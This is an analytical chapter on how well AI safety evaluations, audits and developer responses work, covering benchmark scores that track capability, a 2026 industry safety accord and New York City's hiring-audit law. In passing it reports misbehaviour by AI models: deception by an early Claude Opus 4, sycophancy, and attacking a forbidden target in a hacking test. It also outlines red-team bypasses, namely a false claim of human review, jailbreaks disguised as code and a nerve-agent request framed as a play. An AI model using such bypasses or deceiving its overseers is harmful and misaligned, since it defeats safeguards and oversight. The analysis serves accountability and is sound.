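With benchmarks, researchers can test directly whether an unsafe system would probably pass. If a safety score mostly reflects how capable a model is, a very capable but dangerous model will score well. In 2024, Ren and colleagues measured how common this problem was among safety benchmarks.

They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 ordinary tests of abilities such as mathematics and common sense. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of these scores on which the models differed most. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation, so they used it as each model's capability score. For each safety benchmark, they calculated the correlation between the models' ranking on the benchmark and their ranking by capability. A negative correlation means that more capable models tended to get worse safety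 scores. For comparison, the ability tests had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another.

| Safety benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | The model recognises everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | It writes replies that people tend to prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | It treats groups alike in decisions such as loans | 0.33 |
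| Human-written jailbreaks | It resists tricks for getting harmful answers | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | It doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | It lacks knowledge relevant to biological weapons | −0.88 |

Scores on around half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with model capability. A developer could have raised its ETHICS score just by training a larger model, then announced progress on machine ethics. But a model that can identify the right action may still not take it, and the more capable models tended to be more sycophantic.

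An evaluation's scoring rule can matter as much as its subject. Calibration is how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy, and researchers often measure it with the Brier score, on which lower is better. If a model is right with frequency p(c) when it states confidence c, its Brier score is the average of [p(c) − c]² + p(c)[1 − p(c)]. Only the first term measures calibration, while the second shrinks as the model becomes very accurate.

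Suppose one assistant says it is 60% sure of every answer and is right 60% of the time. Its score is 0 + 0.24 = 0.24. Another says it is certain of every answer and is right 90% of the time, for a score of 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10. The second assistant gets the better, lower score even though it never warns that it might be wrong. Among the language models that Ren and colleagues studied, Brier scores had a 0.96 correlation with accuracy, while a measure based on the first term alone had a correlation of only 0.20.

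A benchmark can still be useful when its scores correlate with capability. If larger models repeat fewer falsehoods, their users benefit, whatever the cause. The developer misleads people only if it credits its safety work for the improvement or implies that the model is safer overall. A more capable model can also deserve a lower safety score. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) points out that GPT-5 may be judged less safe than the much older GPT-2 because GPT-5 can produce harmful output, such as weapon designs, that GPT-2 can't.

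In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) gave two knowledge exams to 21 models released in 2024 and 2025. The more knowledgeable models did better on customer service tasks (a correlation of 0.60) but worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios (−0.44). The second correlation was weaker in a larger group of 40 models (−0.16), though the difference could be due to chance. Knowledge was barely correlated with resisting jailbreaks among the original 21 models (0.08) and modestly correlated in the larger group (0.34).

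Correlations based on a few models are especially unreliable. Wang and colleagues first found a correlation of −0.64 between two safety benchmarks across seven models, which suggested a trade-off, but the correlation was 0.02 once they had 18 models. Ren and colleagues used 26 models, so the weaker correlations they reported could also change a good deal. Their correlations above 0.8 are harder to dismiss, at least for the models of 2024.

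One of their warnings has held up well. In 2024 they found that scores on half of the bias benchmark BBQ had a correlation of 0.77 with capability, and that Google DeepMind was reporting those scores as a safety measure. The questions in that half come with a passage that gives the answer, and BBQ's designers had included them mainly for comparison with the ambiguous questions. Two years later, Desai and colleagues still found that BBQ accuracy tracked reasoning ability.

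Wang and colleagues also found that a model can do well on the R-Judge benchmark without any judgement. In R-Judge, a model reads records of what AI agents did and labels each one safe or unsafe. Of the 571 records, 52.7% are unsafe. A program that always answers "unsafe" has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.527, so its F1 score is 2 × 0.527/(1 + 0.527), or 0.69. Five of the 21 real models scored lower, although all five could partly distinguish safe records from unsafe ones.

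### Seven criteria

An evaluation gives good reason for reassurance only if it meets two conditions. First, an unsafe system would probably have failed it, which depends on the claim, the test, the threshold and what the evaluator could examine. Second, a bad result would have led to action, which depends on disclosure, a decision based on the result and someone checking the repairs. The table gives a passing and a failing example for each criterion.

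| Criterion | Passes | Fails |
|---|---|---|
| The claim is stated | METR reviewed the claim that the risk from Anthropic's models was low in July 2026 | A company announces only that experts "red-teamed" its model |
| An unsafe system would probably fail | In OpenAI's hacking test, an older model attacked the forbidden target in 55.4% of runs | On R-Judge, always answering "unsafe" beats five real models |
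| The threshold is fixed beforehand | Pollution auditors in Gujarat compared their readings with a legal limit | A city sets a limit of 5% wrong answers after learning that its chatbot got 4.7% wrong |
| The evaluator controls the scope and has enough access | The European Commission can evaluate a model itself and demand the source code | OpenAI decides what its embedded assessors may see |
| Limits and bad results are disclosed | Transluce will disclose which requests for access OpenAI refused | The organisers of three of the six early red-team exercises published no examples of what they found |
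| A named decision depends on the result | The score on Canada's impact assessment sets a department's duties | METR's misalignment review had no known decision attached |
| Someone checks the fixes | Microsoft's attackers return after each repair | Outsiders could rarely tell whether the problems in the early exercises had gone away |

A single criterion isn't enough to tell whether an evaluation is only for show. METR's misalignment review failed one because it had no known decision attached. But METR told the public that Anthropic's evidence was "far from adequate" for ruling out misalignment, which an evaluator is unlikely to do in a review done for show. Gujarat's auditors met one criterion because they had a clear legal limit to check plants against, but under the old payment system they falsely reported that most of the offending plants complied with it.

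Some criteria can partly substitute for others. As the example of the 100 models showed, publishing results can help customers even when the developer ignores the results, and a developer that acts on results can protect people who never see them. But no other criterion can substitute for using a test that an unsafe system would probably fail. If an unsafe system would have passed anyway, publishing the result and basing a decision on it only spread the mistake.

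A company could still satisfy all seven criteria with a trivial claim. It might claim that its chatbot never gives anthrax recipes in French, hire a demanding auditor, publish everything and withdraw the product if it fails. The evaluation would be sound, but the claim it tests also has to be the one that reassures people. If the company advertises its chatbot as "safe", this test doesn't support that.

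### Question banks and reporting standards

Feffer, Sinha and colleagues propose a question bank for organisers to work through before, during and after red-teaming. The questions for before an exercise cover the model version, existing safeguards, the threat model, the threshold of acceptable risk and the criteria for success. Those for the exercise itself cover the testers' instructions, methods and access, and whether their resources match those of a real adversary. Afterwards, organisers record who will see the reports, who must carry out each fix and how to tell whether it worked.

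The question bank covers most of the seven criteria and is particularly thorough about fixes. It also has questions about things the criteria leave out, such as the testers' incentives and the team's blind spots. The answers help show whether the team would have broken an unsafe model, but no question addresses that directly. An organiser could answer every question about a team that breaks safe and unsafe models equally often. The bank also has no question about which release decision depends on the result.

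Organisers can answer the bank's questions privately. For published reports, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues suggest a shorter minimum:

- the resources that the exercise used
- whether it succeeded by goals set earlier
- the fixes that followed
- any other relevant evaluation of the same system

More recent standards are mostly for other types of evaluation. According to Wang and colleagues, BenchmarkCards set out a benchmark's objectives, methods, intended uses and limitations. Naming the intended uses would help a buyer notice when a developer cites the benchmark for something else. Other standards include STREAM, for chemical and biological tests, and Audit Cards, for the context of an evaluation.

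None of these forms can make an evaluation good. A company could truthfully write that it set no threshold and that nobody is responsible for the fixes. But readers would then know what the evaluation lacked, which they can't learn from a statement that experts tested the model.

### The White House accord

Companies can promise an audit and still leave much undecided, as a current American agreement shows. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now includes xAI, signed an accord on AI safety. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) gives its formal title as the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to adopt internal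 controls, have an "independent external auditor" assess whether the controls work, and set up a board committee to evaluate the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but a news report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) calls it "nonbinding".

The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on some. Stan (2026), in *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December*, lists five commitments for each company:

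- By 31 December 2026, it will form an internal team to monitor model safety.
- By the same date, it will hire an external auditor.
- By the same date, it will announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls.
- By 31 January 2027, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls.
- By the same date, it will aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

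So the auditor's general task is fixed, but the specific claims to check are not. Companies must hire their auditors a month before they need standards for the controls, so the two sides may sign a contract without knowing what the auditor will measure. An auditor hired early could point out weak spots in a draft standard, but would then be judging the company against rules the auditor had helped write.

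The thresholds may well be in place before auditing starts, which is good. But they are "internal" standards, and the deadlines don't require all six companies to adopt the same ones. A company that sets itself an easy standard could get a favourable audit despite weak controls, so an unsafe system might pass.

None of the five dated commitments gives the auditor a minimum level of access, a right to widen the scope or permission to publish. If the reports go only to a committee of the company's board, the public will hear that an audit took place and will have to trust the board to act on it. The board may have little to act on by January. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. An auditor hired on 31 December would have one month before the committee is due to meet, and METR's November work at Anthropic took more than eleven weeks.

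The dated commitments also don't require a company to fix what the auditor finds or to delay a release. In an interview for Rubio-Licht (2026), *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, Miranda Bogen said that to avoid becoming a "checkbox exercise", outside evaluation needs measurement standards, channels for reporting failed checks to relevant outsiders, compulsory repairs and a clear division of responsibilities. The accord provides for standards of a sort and a channel to the board. Compulsory repairs would probably need a law, and the signatories wrote only that it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law over time.

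It is too early to say these audits are only for show, since most of them have presumably not begun. By hiring auditors at the same time, six of the world's richest companies could also build the auditing capacity that defenders of weak evaluations hope for. But meeting the deadline doesn't prove that an audit is serious. A company could meet it by hiring a firm to confirm that a safety team exists, or by hiring one that can choose which logs to examine, question staff and publish what it finds. Outsiders will be able to tell which kind of audit each company has bought if they can read the auditors' contracts.

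## Whether evaluations change what developers do

A tester who finds a fault in a released model can usually only report it. The developer may then retrain the model, add a filter, limit who can use the product, or change nothing. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, by Stephen Casper and three colleagues, counts how often developers visibly respond. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, published it in November 2026.

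### How the Belfer Center counted responses

The researchers collected 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. They drew 1,120 separate findings from these reports and narrowed them down in two steps:

- They kept 211 findings that reported a problem on the basis of evidence, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and might be a credible safety hazard under developers' own public safety frameworks.
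- Of those, 179 also met criteria for significant risk that the researchers had set in advance.

Using the developers' frameworks was a sensible choice, because companies can't easily dismiss a type of hazard that they have already promised to manage.

The researchers then looked for a specific mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a limit on access. The mitigation had to be proportionate to the risk, and the company had to document it publicly and explicitly attribute it to the finding. For 154 of the 179 findings (86%), they found no response that met all these conditions.

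The table applies the conditions to an invented case. A university lab reports that a chatbot will explain how to make a nerve agent if the user asks for the recipe as a scene in a play.

| What the developer does next | Does it count as a response? |
|---|---|
| Announces a new filter for chemical weapons and credits the lab's report | Yes, if the filter is adequate |
| Announces the same filter without mentioning the report | No, because nothing links it to the finding |
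| Tells the lab privately that it has fixed the problem | No, because the public can't see it |
| Thanks the lab publicly and promises to keep improving | No, because it names no mitigation |
| Credits the lab but blocks only the word "play" | Probably not, because the fix is too small for the risk |

The attribution rule is the most debatable. A company that quietly blocks the trick gets no credit in the count. But without the rule, the researchers would have had to guess why a company improved its safeguards, and might have credited an outside report for a change the company had already planned. The 86% therefore measures how often an outside finding had no visible effect, not how often a danger remained.

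The study also has two smaller limitations. One report can contribute several findings about the same weakness, so the 154 findings may represent fewer than 154 separate failures to act. Developers had less than three months to respond to reports from late August 2026 before the study came out.

Governments showed few signs of responding either. Belfer Center researchers documented policy uptake for 40 of the 211 findings, and only one case involved binding action. Some uptake may not be visible. UK AISI says its evaluations help governments prepare for new risks, and officials can prepare without announcing it.

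### What a missing record can mean

Researchers in this study found a response to 14% of the findings. If nobody documented a fix that never happened, that figure is the share of findings that developers fixed, multiplied by the share of those fixes that they documented well enough to count. Developers could therefore have fixed anywhere from 14% of the findings, if they documented every fix, to all of them, if they documented only 14% of their fixes.

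| Share of fixes that developers document (d) | Share of findings they fixed (f) | Chance that a finding with no record was fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 14% | 0% |
| 50% | 28% | 16% |
| 20% | 70% | 65% |
| 14% | 100% | 100% |

Nobody outside the companies knows which row is closest to the truth. Developers have some legitimate reasons for documenting few fixes. Describing a fix in detail can teach attackers a trick that still works on other models. Outside testers will also sometimes report a problem that the developer's own staff are already fixing, because developers do much of the testing themselves. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards and classed 68% of them as internal. But developers may also leave problems unfixed, because fixes cost money and can make a product refuse harmless requests, and usually no law requires them to act on an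 outsider's report.

The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 2026, and found published safety results for 31 of them, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). Only nine of those models had results available by launch. The count doesn't show how many models were tested, because the companies could have tested many of the others privately.

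A university that wants to offer the chatbot to chemistry students needs to know whether the nerve agent trick still works in the version it is buying. If the developer has published nothing, the university can try the trick itself, but a refusal might mean only that the developer has blocked that wording, so the university has to assume the fault may still be there. The 86% is therefore a fair estimate of how often outsiders have no public fix to rely on, though it is a poor estimate of how often developers neglect problems.

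### Fixes after government testing

The count also leaves out findings that testers never published. This matters most for government institutes, which often test models before release and report directly to the developer. If the developer fixes a fault and neither side publishes anything, the evaluation led to a fix that researchers cannot count. They also cannot count unpublished findings that developers ignored.

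OpenAI and Anthropic each described some of this private work in September 2025. According to OpenAI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a web browser for its user. An intruder who combined these flaws with an attack on the AI itself could have taken over the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on websites where they were logged in. CAISI's attack worked about half the time. OpenAI reported fixing the flaws within one business day, though the product had already been released when CAISI tested it.

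The British institute, AISI, started testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025, before ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 came out that summer. It sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses. OpenAI responded to some with engineering fixes and to others by changing how it enforced its policies or retraining its classifiers.

Anthropic gave both institutes early versions of the classifiers that screen Claude's conversations for dangerous content. The testers got past a classifier by falsely stating that a human had already reviewed the conversation, and Anthropic patched the flaw. The testers also built a universal jailbreak, a method that works for many different harmful requests, by disguising the harmful exchanges in code. In response, Anthropic redesigned its safeguards against that whole class of attack. This is better evidence of influence than a patch, because Anthropic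 changed its design and credited the testers with prompting the change.

Both companies chose which cases to report, and both had reason to make the partnership look productive. Their accounts therefore show that government testing can lead to fixes, but not how often it does. The institutes also had advantages that most outside testers lack, including non-public information about the safeguards and months of contact with the engineers.

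Even when a developer fixes a problem promptly, the fix needs checking. *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), a commentary in the AI news publication Transformer, points out that AISI couldn't verify that the final safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 worked, so the public had to rely on OpenAI's word.

#### Delayed and restricted releases

There is much less evidence that evaluations have delayed or stopped a release, and none of the six early red-team exercises did so. One of the closest documented cases is Claude Opus 4. In 2025, Apollo Research tested an early version and found that it deceived people so often that Apollo advised Anthropic not to deploy it, even internally. Anthropic published this advice in the model's system card and released a later version in May.

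Anthropic wrote that it had reduced the model's tendency to follow system prompts too readily, which it thought was the underlying fault. It was fairly confident that the final version had no serious problem of this kind, but it had not repeated Apollo's exact tests on that version. It's also hard to tell whether Apollo's advice delayed anything, since Anthropic was still training the model and would probably have replaced the early version anyway.

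Anthropic's own tests had a clearer effect on the same release. The company's safety policy required stricter protections for any model that could substantially help someone with basic technical training make a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon. Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 could give such help, so it released the model with extra filters and tighter security for the weights. The tests could have this effect because Anthropic had decided beforehand what it would do if the results were worrying.

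Such commitments depend on the company's willingness to keep them, and if the company can change them, a tester can't predict what a bad result will lead to. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that the leading developers' frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds and clear authority to make decisions. The institute, which campaigns for stronger AI safety measures, also urged Anthropic to reverse a "walk-back" of its commitments to pause in version 3.0 of its policy.

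Governments may be starting to attach consequences to evaluations. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) describes an unpublished US framework for evaluating which frontier models companies can release. The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the policy under freedom of information law and sued to get it. The government sent 132 pages, but Marcus considers the framework only "very partly" revealed. If officials use the framework to hold back a model, evaluations may already affect releases more than public records show, but outsiders could not judge whether officials apply it consistently.

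### New York City's audits of hiring software

Laws can require better records. New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021*, which took effect in July 2023, requires employers to have an independent auditor check certain hiring tools for bias every year. Employers must post a summary of the results on their website and tell candidates that they use the tool. The law covers software based on machine learning or AI, whether or not it is generative.

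The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. If a tool advances 60 of 200 men (30%) and 51 of 200 women (25.5%), the ratio for women is 0.85. Under a rule of thumb in American employment law, a ratio below 0.8 may indicate discrimination. The city's audit law doesn't set a minimum, so an employer whose tool scores 0.4 can comply with it by publishing that figure, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

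#### How few audits researchers found

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues trained 155 students to search for audits as a job seeker might, spending up to half an hour on each employer. The students found audit reports for 18 of 391 employers and notices to candidates for 13. Among the 267 employers that were hiring in New York at the time, they found audit reports for 14, a similar rate.

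Nobody can know how many of the roughly 95% of employers without a posted audit broke the law. The law applies only if an employer relies on the tool alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Two employers could therefore use identical software and have different duties, and each decides for itself whether it is covered. An employer without a posted audit might not use such a tool, might consider itself exempt, might never have heard of the law, or might have hidden a bad result. Wright and colleagues call this uncertainty "null compliance".

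They also asked employers directly, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them. Another company used automated tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York, to comply with the law. A count of published audits would have missed this change in the company's behavior.

#### What employers published

Employers have a financial reason to withhold bad results. The maximum fine is $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation, and a discrimination lawsuit based on a published audit could cost far more. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for *Auditing Work* (2024), a companion study of 16 practitioners and experts, said many, perhaps most, tools on the market fall below that level. Several also had clients who paid for an audit and then declined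 to post it.

For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) searched for more than a year and found 116 audits in 44 reports, covering about 2% of the Fortune 500 companies. Of these audits, 53% had at least one ratio below 0.8. This can be at least partly reconciled with the earlier result because each audit contains many ratios, about 30 on average in the earlier reports. If 9 in 386 ratios are low and the ratios are independent, an audit with 30 ratios has about a 50% chance of including at least one low ratio.

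Missing information makes even a good ratio doubtful. In 83% of the audits, some applicants had not given their race or sex, and auditors left them out of the calculation. If a group has *a* known applicants, of whom *s* advanced, and *x* applicants are missing this information, the group's true selection rate could be as low as *s*/(*a* + *x*), which is the rate if all *x* belonged to the group and were rejected. In the example above, if 40 rejected applicants had left their sex blank and all were women, the rate for women would fall from 25.5% to 51/240, or about 21%, and the ratio from 0.85 to 0.71.

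Under this worst-case assumption, 70% of the ratios that Gerchick and colleagues could check might be below 0.8. If the missing applicants resembled the others in race and sex, the figure would be 28%. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on applicants the auditors knew nothing about.

The law allows auditors to use test data when an employer has too little real data, and a few auditors used a random number generator to produce applicants' scores. Random scores tend to be similar across groups, so a biased tool would have passed. Many employers also seem to have stopped after one audit, or at least stopped posting them. Gerchick and colleagues found 2024 successors for only 13 of 25 reports from 2023.

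#### What the state found about enforcement

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law mainly by responding to complaints. This is a weak method because rejected candidates rarely know that software scored them, let alone how much weight the employer gave the score.

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called enforcement of New York City's AI hiring law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city department that enforces the law had reviewed 32 published audits and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The staff also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, and 75% never reached the department.

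The department agreed to carry out most of the comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints and written procedures for staff. Outsiders can later check whether it has done so. The employers' audits rarely lead to such commitments, because the law doesn't require an employer to respond to a bad ratio.

The city could make missing audits more informative by requiring employers who consider their tools exempt to file a short statement explaining why. It could also keep all the audits in one public register, as Gerchick and colleagues recommend. An employer that used a hiring tool but had neither an audit in the register nor an exemption statement on file would then clearly be breaking the law.

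### Follow-up duties in other industries

Older industries have procedures for handling faults that investigators find. Each US example below solves a different part of the problem.

| Field | What happens after a finding | What AI could borrow |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation | The National Transportation Safety Board can't order changes, but the Department of Transportation must reply to its recommendations within 90 days and explain any refusal | A duty to answer, even if the answer is no |
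| Drugs | The Food and Drug Administration publishes warning letters to manufacturers, normally asks for a reply within 15 working days, and evaluates the corrections before closing a case | A check on the repair by someone other than the company |
| Finance | The board that inspects audit firms keeps its criticisms of a firm's quality controls private for a year, and publishes them if the firm hasn't dealt with them by then | Secrecy that depends on fixing the problem |

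The aviation rule would be the easiest to copy. Every recommendation has a public status, so anyone can count how many the government accepted, refused or left open. If AI developers had to answer each serious finding, researchers would no longer have to guess what a lack of response meant. The chatbot's developer, for example, could write that it had fixed the nerve agent trick, that it disagreed with the lab, or that it had already withdrawn that version.

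The finance rule addresses the best argument for keeping fixes secret. A developer could describe a jailbreak and its repair privately to an evaluator, who would test the repair. The public would learn the details only if the developer missed the deadline, or perhaps once the details were harmless. Regulators would need to take some care over what they published after a missed deadline, because working instructions for bypassing a safeguard would harm the public as well as the developer. They could instead publish the type of fault and its severity.

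Audits can have some effect when auditors check whether their recommendations were followed and can recommend a penalty. The New York City Comptroller, a different office from the state's, checked whether the 47th Street Business Improvement District had carried out the recommendations of an earlier audit. The district had not carried out all of them, and the comptroller called on the city to withhold its funds. The district then signed its first contract with the city's small business agency since 2019. This is only one case, and it was reported by the office that did the audit.

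A binding response can still be inadequate. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in October 2018, the US Federal Aviation Administration ordered airlines to revise the flight manual. The order was quick, public and specific. A second 737 MAX crashed in March 2019 after the same flight-control system again pushed the nose down, and regulators around the world grounded the aircraft only after that. Anyone counting documented responses also has to consider whether each one was adequate, which is the hardest condition to judge from outside.

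The Belfer Center's researchers recommend that the AI industry adopt formal mechanisms for access, response, repair, verification and follow-up, based on those in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. Comparing industries shows that AI lacks many of these mechanisms, but it does not show how much they would raise the share of problems that developers fix. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) argues for giving evaluators access similar to that of employees. These evaluators could do some of the verification, since they could examine a developer's internal systems and ask its staff about a repair.

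Some features of the older systems would need to change. A developer that updates its models every few months might replace a faulty model before its 90-day reply was due, so the duty to answer would have to carry over to the replacement until someone had shown that the fault was gone. Repairs to a model are also harder to verify than the replacement of an aircraft part, which a mechanic can confirm, because an evaluator has to search again for ways around the model's new training or filter.

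Regulators in older industries can also stop a dangerous product. Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can ask the developer of a general-purpose AI model to restrict, withdraw or recall it, and can fine a developer that refuses. That could work for a chatbot that runs on the developer's own computers. But a developer can't recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, and anyone with a copy can decline updates or remove the safeguards. For those models, a duty to act on dangerous findings has to apply before release.
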